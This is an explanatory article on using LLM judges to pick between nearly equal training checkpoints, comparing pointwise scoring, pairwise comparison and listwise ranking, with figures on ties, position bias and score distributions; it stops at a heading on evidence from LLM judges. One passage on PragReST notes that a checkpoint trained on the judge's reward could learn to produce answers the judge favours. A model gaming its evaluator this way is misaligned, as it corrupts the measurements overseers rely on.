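# Pointwise, pairwise and listwise LLM judging for choosing between nearly equal checkpoints

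## Choosing between nearly equal checkpoints with an LLM judge

Training a language model adjusts its parameters in many small steps, and developers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. The word also covers sibling models from the same effort, such as two runs of one recipe with different learning rates. Usually only one checkpoint goes on to release or to the next stage of work, so developers have to choose. When the model's job is to write open-ended answers, there is no answer key, and many teams use another language model, an LLM judge, to compare the checkpoints. This gets difficult late in training, because the candidates are nearly equal and the judge's assessments are noisy.

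### Why late checkpoints are so close, and why the choice remains

Two late checkpoints of one run share nearly all of their training. Many schedules also shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, towards zero at the end, so the last steps barely change the model. Every pretraining run in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) finishes this way. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points across the final 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that training can add more noise than signal over a small number of steps. Reinforcement learning is less stable, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint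 Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* that checkpoints from nearby steps can differ a good deal in how well they generalise.

Checkpoints of nearly equal quality can still word their answers differently. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, compared a small base model with three checkpoints from its later training. They drew 16 independent answers per model to each of 128 prompts, and about 8,170 of the 8,192 answers were distinct. So the answers a judge compares will nearly always differ, whether or not the difference has anything to do with quality.

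Choosing among a run's checkpoints may bring little gain over keeping the last one. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) report that the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 points of accuracy across 75 fine-tuning runs, which is enough to matter. But in the 60 mathematical runs where they tested selection on fresh questions, picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Picking by validation loss (how improbable the reference answers are under the model) did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last one. A run may therefore contain a good checkpoint that a team can't identify. Keeping the last checkpoint is a reasonable default, but it doesn't help when the candidates come from parallel runs,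 because none of them is the last.

### How published projects choose

The most common rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest score on held-out examples. In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long documents, tested it every two steps for 120 steps, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, or the earlier one if two tied. Their validation set had 128 examples, so each example changed accuracy by 0.8 points. With some 60 candidates, a few lucky answers can determine which checkpoint scores highest.

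The choice of checkpoint also depends on what the score measures. In *AdaTutor* (2026), a project on tutoring models, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss reached 88.55% accuracy after full five-turn tutoring sessions, while the checkpoint chosen on those sessions reached 91.92%. This gap is biased upward because the same sessions were used to choose the winner and to score it. *PragReST* (2026), on the understanding of implied meaning, already uses a judge model for selection, choosing the checkpoint with the highest share of held-out answers that the judge accepts as correct. The same judge also supplied the training reward, so a checkpoint that had learned to produce answers the judge favors would also score well at selection.

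Nguyen and colleagues choose a checkpoint without a validation set. They take the questions from the most recent stretch of training and rank them by how uncertain the model was about its own answers, measured by the average negative log-probability of the words it produced. They keep only the most uncertain few per cent and choose the checkpoint with the highest average reward on those. They reason that easy questions no longer separate the candidates. Their results tend to favour the method, but many of the gains are small compared with the spread between random seeds. On one competition benchmark, the checkpoint they chose scored 7.5% with a standard deviation of 6.1, against 6.7% for the last checkpoint.

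*ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on model compression, uses a more cautious rule. The selector compares two checkpoints on the same 313 problems, with four answers to each, and picks the one with the higher average score only if a paired significance test gives p < 0.05. Otherwise it keeps the smaller model. Unlike most selection rules, this one specifies in advance what to do when the evidence is too weak to choose. In one decision, the scores were 28.8 and 27.6 with p = 0.37, so the selector kept the smaller model.

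For free-form writing, all of these scores require either an answer key or a judge. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* used judged win rate to choose a model for rewriting web documents as training data. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Each candidate produced 400 rewrites, and two judge models compared pairs of rewrites in both orders of presentation, with ties allowed. The paper converted the verdicts into Elo ratings (the system chess uses), and then into an expected win rate against a fixed reference model. At three of four model sizes, it used the top-scoring checkpoint. At the one-billion size, it used a checkpoint that scored 0.7 points below the top, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the judging did not settle which of the two was better.

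### The judge and the three protocols

A judge is a language model that a team prompts to assess the answers of other models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context, and returns an evaluation. The context includes whatever else the judge needs, such as the criteria, scale and output format.

Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging differ in how many answers the judge is given at once. In pointwise scoring, also called absolute scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, or declares a tie if its instructions allow one. In listwise ranking, it ranks three or more answers to the same prompt.

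Take the question "Why do we see lightning before we hear thunder?" and three answers, all correct:

- Answer A: "Light travels far faster than sound, so the flash reaches you almost at once. The thunder lags by about three seconds per kilometre."
- Answer B: "Light is much faster than sound, so the flash arrives first."
- Answer C: "Light travels faster than sound. The thunder comes later because sound needs more time to cover the same distance."

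The prompts below are shortened, and the outputs are invented to show their form.

| Protocol | Prompt to the judge | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | "Rate this answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, helpfulness and clarity." The question and answer A follow. | 8 (in separate calls, B and C also get 8) |
| Pairwise comparison | "Which answer is better? Reply A, B or tie." The question and answers A and B follow. | A |
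| Listwise ranking | "Rank these answers from best to worst." The question and all three answers follow. | A, C, B |

The pointwise judge gave all three answers the same score, so A's small advantage doesn't show. The pairwise and listwise outputs keep an order, but neither shows whether A is excellent or only the best of several poor answers. Real prompts vary a good deal. The pointwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step before giving a number, and the pairwise prompt in *UPA* (2026) has it choose from five verdicts, ranging from "much better" for one answer through a tie to "much better" for the other.

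Checking whether a verdict is right requires a reference label, meaning a human or other trusted assessment of the same answers. Reference labels can also be wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, with one vote per comparison. If a voter preferred the worse answer, every judge that picks the better answer will appear wrong on that item.

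### One prompt and the whole test set

Suppose a team has five late checkpoints and 800 test prompts. Each checkpoint answers each prompt once, in about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes 4,000 answers and about two million tokens. The best checkpoint's answer is truly better than the runner-up's on 440 of the prompts (55%) and worse on the other 360, but the team doesn't know this.

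A judge's ability to pick the better of two answers to one prompt is different from its ability to identify the better checkpoint when its verdicts are added up over 800 prompts.

A more accurate judge can pick the wrong checkpoint if it favours one checkpoint's style. In this example, the best checkpoint gives the better answer on 440 of 800 prompts and the runner-up on the other 360. A judge that picks the better answer 70% of the time, whichever checkpoint wrote it, gives the best checkpoint 308 wins correctly and 108 by mistake, on average. The best checkpoint still wins, by 416 to 384, but its lead shrinks from 80 prompts to 32. A second judge favours the runner-up's style, and recognises the runner-up's better answers 90% of the time but the best checkpoint's only 70%. This judge is right on 632 prompts, or 79%, but picks the runner-up by 456 to 344.

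Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) built *JuStRank*, a benchmark that measures how well judges rank systems. Tests of judges on single answers count errors but ignore how those errors are distributed across the systems being compared, which is what matters for a ranking. When they compared judges' ability to rank 63 systems with scores on an established single-answer benchmark, the better judges of single answers were not always better at ranking systems.

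Han and Kim found similar results more recently when they had five current judge models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. The judges agreed poorly with the human votes on single comparisons, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings of the systems and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 (0 is no relation and 1 is the same order). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a tau of 0.89 with a kappa of only 0.30. Weak individual verdicts can therefore produce a good ranking, but they don't do so reliably.

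Neither study settles how well LLM judges can distinguish close checkpoints, because both compared widely different systems from many developers. A high correlation is easier to reach when the systems are many and varied, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out for search engines. That paper leaves open whether judges can separate strong systems with small but meaningful differences.

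Good overall agreement can also be misleading. According to *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's scores can correlate at about 0.5 with the reference labels across a whole dataset while the judge remains weak at picking the best answer to any one prompt. Part of the correlation arises because some prompts get good answers from all the candidates, and the judge scores those answers higher. That part doesn't help in choosing a checkpoint, since all the candidates answer the same prompts.

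### Where the noise comes from

The choice of prompts is one source of noise, since another 800 equally good prompts would have given a somewhat different result. Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. Even if each model always answered a given question the same way, a fresh set of questions would typically move either score by about five, so a lead of two is little evidence that one model is better.

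Scores also vary because a model usually samples its words, so the same checkpoint writes a different answer the next time. Wang splits the total variance of a score into these two parts: the variance across questions in the model's average score on each, plus the average variance across repeated answers to the same question. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the first part, because similar models score low on the same questions. The cancelling should work best for close checkpoints. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software tasks, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the answers.

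The judge may also sample its verdict, which adds more randomness. Han and Kim gave each judge the same 500 comparisons three times. One judge gave the same final verdict all three times on every comparison, while another did so on only 81% of them. Some studies don't account for this variation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reuse the first score a judge gives each answer, and they state that their error estimates exclude the variation between repeated calls.

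Bias in the judge is the most dangerous of the four because it doesn't average out. More prompts, more answers per prompt and more judge calls all shrink the random errors, but they don't reduce a consistent preference for one checkpoint's style. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that the usual practice accounts for sampling variability but not for uncertainty about the quality of the judge. A judged win rate can therefore have a narrow error bar even when the judge is biased. Some biases matter less among checkpoints than among rival products. Three of the five judges that Han and Kim tested favoured systems from their own provider, but sibling checkpoints would benefit from that about equally. A bias towards long answers still matters if one checkpoint has drifted towards writing more.

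Four properties decide how well each protocol copes with all this:

- Consistency: the judge gives the same verdict when nothing relevant to quality has changed.
- Discriminative power: the judge detects a small real difference in quality and gets its direction right.
- Calibration: a stated score or probability matches the thing it claims to measure.
- Cost: the judge calls and tokens that a team must pay for to reach a decision.

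## Absolute scoring: what a single score keeps and loses

When two late checkpoints get the same pointwise score on a prompt, the score doesn't help a team choose between them. But the judge computes more information than the score contains, and the team can often recover some of it.

### From rubric to number

The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer, a rubric and a scale. The rubric defines quality, either by listing criteria or by describing what each score means. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail and ethicality, and to return an integer from 1 to 9.

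At the place where the score belongs, the judge assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A team can keep the probabilities of the permitted scores, discard the others and rescale what is left so that it adds up to one. This is the judgment distribution. If p(s) is the probability of score s, there are three common ways to get a single number out of it:

- The most likely score, or mode, is the s with the highest p(s). A judge prints this score under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token.
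- A sampled score is a random draw from the distribution, so it can change from one call to the next.
- The mean is the sum of s × p(s) over all the scores on the scale. Some papers call it the expected, soft or probability-weighted score.

The first two need only the judge's text. The mean needs the probabilities themselves, or enough sampled scores to estimate it.

### Two answers that both score 8

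Take answers A and B from the lightning question, each of which got 8 out of 10. Suppose the distributions behind those scores looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.8 |

A's mean score is 7 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.30 = 8.2. The most likely scores are tied, but A's mean is 0.4 higher.

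Sampling one score for each answer is a poor substitute for reading the score probabilities. A would score higher 45% of the time and B 13% of the time, with ties the other 42%. Averaging several samples reduces the noise, but slowly. With ten scores per answer, the difference between the two averages still has a standard error of about 0.27, compared with a true difference of 0.4. Reading the probabilities gives the same information from one call, without sampling noise.

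The 0.4 measures only the judge's leaning, which could come from the extra detail in answer A or from a preference for longer answers. Wang and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of whether such small leanings carry any information about quality.

### How much the mean recovers

Wang and colleagues used four judges: GPT-4o and three much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. Prometheus-2-7B was trained specifically for judging. The judges assessed pairs of answers from two datasets with human preference labels. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. MT-Bench is a set of conversations on varied topics, and the researchers used only the 1,132 pairs on which the human raters all agreed. A judge got one point for scoring the better answer higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order.

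The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, which included both pointwise and pairwise settings. For pointwise scoring alone, the mean had the higher overall RewardBench accuracy with every judge, whether or not the judge wrote out its reasoning first. The gains varied a lot. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o rose from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. When Prometheus wrote its reasoning first, it gained only 0.3 points.

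Nearly all of the gain comes from ties. The table below shows how often the most likely scores tied when the judge gave no written reasoning, and how accurate the mean was on the tied pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Scale | Ties on RewardBench | Mean's accuracy on them | Ties on MT-Bench | Mean's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–9 | 17% | 72% | 21% | 62% |
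| GPT-4o | 1–99 | 20% | 73% | 22% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1–9 | 35% | 69% | 45% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1–99 | 24% | 70% | 26% | 65% |

GPT-4o's printed scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs. Getting 72% of those right, instead of receiving half credit for each, adds 3.7 points, close to the 4.0 it gained. On the other pairs, the two methods were almost equally accurate. So the mean helps mainly by picking a winner when the printed scores tie.

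Those are the pairs that matter for close checkpoints, and an accuracy of 62% to 73% on them is useful but far from reliable. These figures may also overstate how well the method works for close checkpoints, because every pair in these datasets has an answer that people agreed was better, even though the judge's scale was too coarse to show it. Two late checkpoints will often produce answers with no such difference, and the mean will still score one slightly higher.

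Using the distribution seems to matter more than the exact formula. Wang and colleagues tried several other ways of comparing two distributions. One of them, a mean that penalises answers with a substantial chance of a low score, reached 88.4% with GPT-4o, against 88.0% for the plain mean. Rounding the mean to the nearest integer, which a team might do for readability, did slightly better than using the most likely score (85.2% against 84.0%) but lost most of the plain mean's gain.

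### Finer scales

An alternative is to give the judge a finer scale. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining a finer scale with expected scores, because coarse integer scores lose information. Whether a finer scale helps by itself depends on how the judge uses it.

When Wang, Zhang and Choi expanded the scoring scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, and their accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The reason seems to be that GPT-4o tends to pick multiples of five, which effectively reduces the 99-point scale to about twenty points. On MT-Bench, with written reasoning, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each number next to one only 0.002.

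The rounded mean, by contrast, improved with the finer scale. Its ties fell from 16% to 3% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy rose by 1.3 and 3.5 points, respectively. The unrounded mean did not improve, since it was already continuous. Its accuracy stayed at 79.3% for Llama and dropped from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o.

Adding points to a scale makes more difference when the scale is coarse. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score 5,000 pairs of answers and checked the results against GPT-4's preferences. The judges tied on between 43% and 69% of pairs on a five-point scale, and on between 23% and 48% on a ten-point scale. With Llama 70B, the finer scale raised the share of pairs in the right order from 50.1% to 61.2%, but also raised the share in the wrong order from 7.4%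 to 11.7%. Based on these net changes, it settled about 72% of the broken ties correctly, close to the rate the mean achieved for GPT-4o.

No single scoring range is best for every dataset and judge. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 across 30 combinations of dataset and small judge model, and each range came first at least once. Choosing the range on a validation set gave better results on fresh data than always using 1–5 or 1–10. In most runs, the mean of the judge's score distribution also beat the most likely score. A team with some human-labelled comparisons can test the ranges with little effort before scoring thousands of answers. A team without them could reasonably start with a scale of nine or ten points and use the mean.

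### Written reasoning before the score

In Wang and colleagues' scoring experiments, the mean did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. The experiments include a version where the judge scores two answers in one prompt. Many judge prompts nonetheless ask for an explanation before the score. Reasoning does help models with mathematics, and a written explanation gives people something to check.

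Their explanation is that reasoning narrows the distribution. On the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5.

Having a judge write an explanation before its score can hide its uncertainty. Suppose an answer is clear but leaves out a detail. A judge that scores immediately might spread its probability over 7, 8 and 9, with a mean of 8. A judge that explains first might start by praising the clarity, which makes a 9 almost certain, or start with the missing detail and end at 7. Either way, the score distribution is narrow because it depends on the one explanation the judge happened to write. The judge could have written a different explanation and given a different score, but a single reading of the probabilities doesn't capture that uncertainty.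 Greedy decoding hides it further because the judge writes the same explanation every time.

This implies that reasoning should lower accuracy more when the mean is used than when the most likely score is used, as it did on RewardBench. Averaged over the four judges, removing the reasoning raised pointwise accuracy by 6.5 points for the mean but only 1.4 points for the most likely score.

That average combines very different results for different judges, however. The three small models gained between 6.6 and 10.6 points with the mean, while GPT-4o gained 0.6 and lost 0.4 on MT-Bench. When only the printed score was used, reasoning helped GPT-4o a little. Its ties on RewardBench fell from 17% to 13%, and its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%. So the result is strong for small judges whose probabilities are readable, but weak for GPT-4o.

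The experiment also used only one reasoning prompt per setting, which asked for a short explanation, and only one explanation per answer. Sampling several explanations and averaging the scores that follow them should restore some of the lost spread, but it requires more calls. Wang and colleagues say they did not test this.

### The case for scoring answers alone

One advantage of pointwise scoring over pairwise and listwise judging is that answers can't influence each other's scores. The judge sees only one answer at a time, so an answer can't gain from coming first in the prompt or from appearing next to a weak one. A checkpoint's scores therefore don't depend on which other checkpoints are being compared.

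This also makes the scores reusable. In the example with five checkpoints and 800 prompts, the team makes 4,000 calls and stores the results. If the team adds a sixth checkpoint later, it needs only 800 more calls to compare it with all the others. The team has to keep the judge, prompt, rubric and scale the same, since changing any of them can change the scores.

It is worth storing the whole distribution rather than one number. Liu and colleagues did this for six small judges, which let them test many ways of combining the judges without running any of them again. In one comparison, their learned method for combining judges reached an average correlation with human ratings of 0.26 using only the printed scores, 0.31 using only the means, and 0.38 using fuller summaries of the probabilities. All three correlations are modest, but keeping only the printed scores would have lowered the best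 one by about a third.

Where probabilities aren't available, averaging repeated scores can partly replace them. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) averaged ten scores per story from a small judge, Qwen3.5-9B. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31 when it sampled its output instead of decoding greedily. They attribute this to averaged samples recovering gradations that greedy decoding discards. Their other five judges showed no such improvement, so a team should check whether extra calls help its own judge.

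Scoring answers one at a time may also work better for small judges. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did better with pointwise means than with any pairwise method they tried on RewardBench, although GPT-4o did better with pairwise ranking. They recommend pointwise scoring without written reasoning for judges the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

The common complaint that absolute scores are too coarse to separate close answers is partly due to how people read the scores. Before rejecting pointwise scoring because of frequent ties, a team should check whether the mean scores are also tied.

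### Where absolute scores fall short

Other problems remain even when a team reads the whole distribution. The most basic is that the judge scores each answer in a separate call, with no record of what it gave the other answers or why, so it has to decide afresh what an 8 means. This does less harm when comparing checkpoints, because they all answer the same prompts. If the judge is stricter about poems than about code, every checkpoint's poem scores lower. But the standard can also shift with the answer. The judge may focus on tone in one answer and factual detail in another, and nothing in the protocol makes it assess both on the same terms. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, attribute inconsistent verdicts to a related fault they call situational preference, in which the judge has no consistent principle for assessing the answers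 to a given question.

A judge that sees only one answer at a time also tends to score generously. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, the preferred answers often got more than 8 out of 10, but two of the larger judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. With most of the scale unused, a small random variation can reverse the order of two answers. When the researchers sampled ten scores for each answer, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Taking the mean of the judge's score distribution removes the rounding and the sampling noise, but it can't separate two good answers if their distributions are the same.

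The layout of the rubric also affects scores, even with only one answer in the prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that a rubric describing each score works like a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges on a five-point rubric, rotating the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite preference, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores, moving the average on one criterion by 0.8 points out of 5 in the worst case.

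The judge's leaning doesn't fully cancel out between checkpoints, even though every answer is scored against the same rubric. With four candidate answers per prompt, switching from the standard order to an average over ten balanced orders changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes are probably broken ties, because scores from a single order are mostly whole numbers and averages over ten orders are not. But a shift in the judge's leaning can also push one answer from 7 to 8 while leaving a near-identical one at 7.

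Under greedy decoding, scoring an answer ten times with the same rubric order achieved only 8% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten different orders gave. Three different orders achieved 70% of it, and five achieved 87%. Random shuffling worked about as well as a balanced design. A team that already plans to collect several scores per answer should shuffle the rubric between them, using the same set of orders for every checkpoint.

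Lastly, the probabilities may be unavailable or incomplete. Some interfaces return only text, and others return only part of the distribution. The OpenAI interface that Wang and colleagues used showed the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a nine-point scale. But on the 99-point scale without written reasoning, the visible scores covered only about 88% of GPT-4o's probability on RewardBench, so the mean was an approximation.

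Full access doesn't guarantee a useful mean either. Girrbach and colleagues had judges rate the answers of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with those of GPT-5-Mini. Using the mean instead of the printed ten-point score raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama-3.3 70B. For Qwen3 14B, it lowered the correlation from 0.40 to −0.15, which is worse than ranking at random. Prometheus didn't follow the instruction to give only a number, so it produced no usable mean. It's not clear in advance which judges will fail like this, so a team should test the mean against the printed score on some labelled pairs before relying on it.

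### What is known about current reasoning judges

The judges Wang and colleagues tested date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to think at length before answering. Thousands of tokens of trained reasoning may catch an error that a quick reading, or a short explanation from GPT-4o, would miss. The finding that reasoning hurts therefore needs new evidence before it is applied to current judges.

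The newer evidence is mixed but mostly points the other way. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more accurate in thinking mode. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, found that thinking helped smaller models more. At around 30 billion parameters, one model family showed no significant improvement with thinking, and another got better at judging reasoning tasks but slightly worse at judging open-ended answers, which are where a team choosing a checkpoint most needs a judge.

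More reasoning doesn't reliably remove the scale's problems. Xu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-OSS models. When the smaller model judged a set of stories, the statistic for position bias in the rubric fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. Feng and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that deeper reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent.

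It is unclear whether the mean still beats the most likely score for a frontier reasoning judge. If the narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured also occurs after long reasoning, the probabilities at the final score will add little, even where the interface shows them. A team would then have to run the judge several times on each answer and average the scores, which is much more expensive when every run includes a long chain of thought.

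## Pairwise comparison: what judging side by side adds and distorts

A pairwise judge doesn't have to score either answer, so it can separate two answers that would both get an 8. But it may do so because of irrelevant differences, which are also easier to see when the answers are side by side.

### How a comparison runs

The judge's prompt contains the question, both answers, the criteria and the permitted verdicts. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) use a typical prompt. They ask the judge which answer better follows the formatting instructions, accept A, B or C (for a tie), and tell the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers.

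A team has to decide whether to allow ties. Without them, the judge must name a winner even when the answers are equally good. If those forced choices split evenly between the checkpoints over 800 prompts, they only add noise. They do more harm if the judge picks by length or tone, because then they all favor the same checkpoint.

The judge should also see each pair in both orders, because many judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges this way, so a judge without position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders on 795 pairs, and on 794 of them it was the second position. Position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality,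 according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which makes it a particular problem when comparing late checkpoints.

Showing each pair once, in random order, takes half as many calls as showing it in both orders. Position bias then roughly balances out over 800 prompts, but it may still have determined any single verdict.

### Combining the two orders

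If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, that answer wins. When the verdicts disagree, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the usual rule, which is to declare a tie or send the pair to a human. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) instead has the judge score the two answers separately from 1 to 5, and records a tie only if the scores are equal.

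Both rules discard the strength of each verdict. A team that can read the judge's probabilities can add them up across the two orders and only then choose a winner. Take answers A and B from the lightning question again, with invented numbers:

| Order | Probability for A | Probability for B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.80 | A |

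The judge chose the first answer in both orders, so the usual rule gives a tie. But it was more confident in A when A came first than in B when B came first, so A wins if we add up the judge's confidence in each answer over both orders.

In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner, instead of combining the two final verdicts, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Under the usual rule of combining verdicts, a judge that always picks the same position ties every comparison. A tie earns half a point, so this judge scores 50%, however well its probabilities track quality.

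Algebra shows why the sum works. Let q be the judge's preference for A in log-odds, and let b be the amount that coming first adds to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. The log-odds of choosing A are q + b when A is first and q − b when it is second. In the example, these are 1.39 and −0.41, so q = 0.49 and b = 0.90. If b is the same in both orders, A's two probabilities add up to more than 1 exactly when q is positive, whatever the size of b.

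Some projects estimate position bias explicitly. *BayesJudge* uses swapped pairs to fit a separate position term for each judge. *DIAL* (2026) builds on the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard way to turn comparisons into quality scores. That model can include answer order as an additional variable. These methods can use verdicts that the usual rule would turn into ties.

Adding probabilities across the two orders helps less when they are extreme. If the judge writes out its reasoning and then gives 99% probability to whichever answer comes first, both answers total 1.00 and tie. If the judge returns only text, a team can run each order a few times and count the verdicts, but this costs more.

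### The argument for comparing

*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring comparisons, which is that absolute scores suffer from subjectivity and inconsistent scales. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. It is easier to tell which of two answers is better than to tell how good either one is.
2. A judge that reads both answers in one context holds them to the same standard, so any drift in the standard cancels.
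3. The verdicts are therefore less noisy, and a small real difference in quality decides more of them.

An invented example shows how much the second step could help. Suppose A is truly 0.4 points better than B. The judge's standard shifts randomly from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge also makes an independent error of the same size in reading each answer. If it scores the answers separately, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1.0, and A comes out ahead 66% of the time. If both answers share one standard, the noise falls to 0.71 and A comes out ahead 71% of the time. This gain is useful, but it depends entirely on how much the standard shifts, so a shared context helps little if the judge already applies its rubric steadily.

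### Evidence from human raters

The first premise predates LLM judges, and its best-known test used people. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned each of 100 workers either to give a number for every item or to pick the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors, with a tie as half an error.

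| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

For taglines and search results there is no correct answer, so the error is how often workers disagreed with each other.

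Comparing was more accurate than scoring on every task. People don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. They make a different and often easier judgment, so their comparisons can contain information that their scores lack, even though comparisons computed from those scores can't. An LLM with two answers in its context needn't score each one first either.

The advantage varied a lot, however, and was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging open-ended writing. Comparing and scoring also differ in more than precision. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six of the experiments and found that, on the subjective tasks, direct comparisons differed more clearly from comparisons derived from scores. Workers may weigh different things when they compare two taglines than when they rate each one.

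A single comparison is also only one bit of information, while a score can say how far apart two items are. To see which matters more, Shah and colleagues modelled both. In their model, a score is the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison shows only whether the difference between two true qualities, plus noise with standard deviation σ_o, is positive or negative. For d items and n judgments in all, the smallest achievable worst-case error per item is

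- dσ_c²/n for scoring
- between 0.0008κ × dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n for comparing, where κ depends on how widely the items differ in quality relative to σ_o, and is at most 1/4.

The number of items and judgments enters both formulas in the same way, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. That depends on whether comparing is sufficiently less noisy than scoring. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up, reaches the same conclusion. The formulas don't establish how much less noisy comparing has to be, because even at κ = 1/4, its upper bound is 400,000 times its lower one. Shah and colleagues suggest measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers, which is also good advice for a team with some human-labelled pairs.

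Their data agree with the theory. When they pooled the answers of five workers, comparisons gave much better estimates of city distances than scores did, but scores were slightly better for counting spelling mistakes, where the two methods were similarly noisy. Comparisons gave the more accurate order in all three tasks they analysed this way, and choosing a checkpoint depends on the order.

### Evidence from LLM judges

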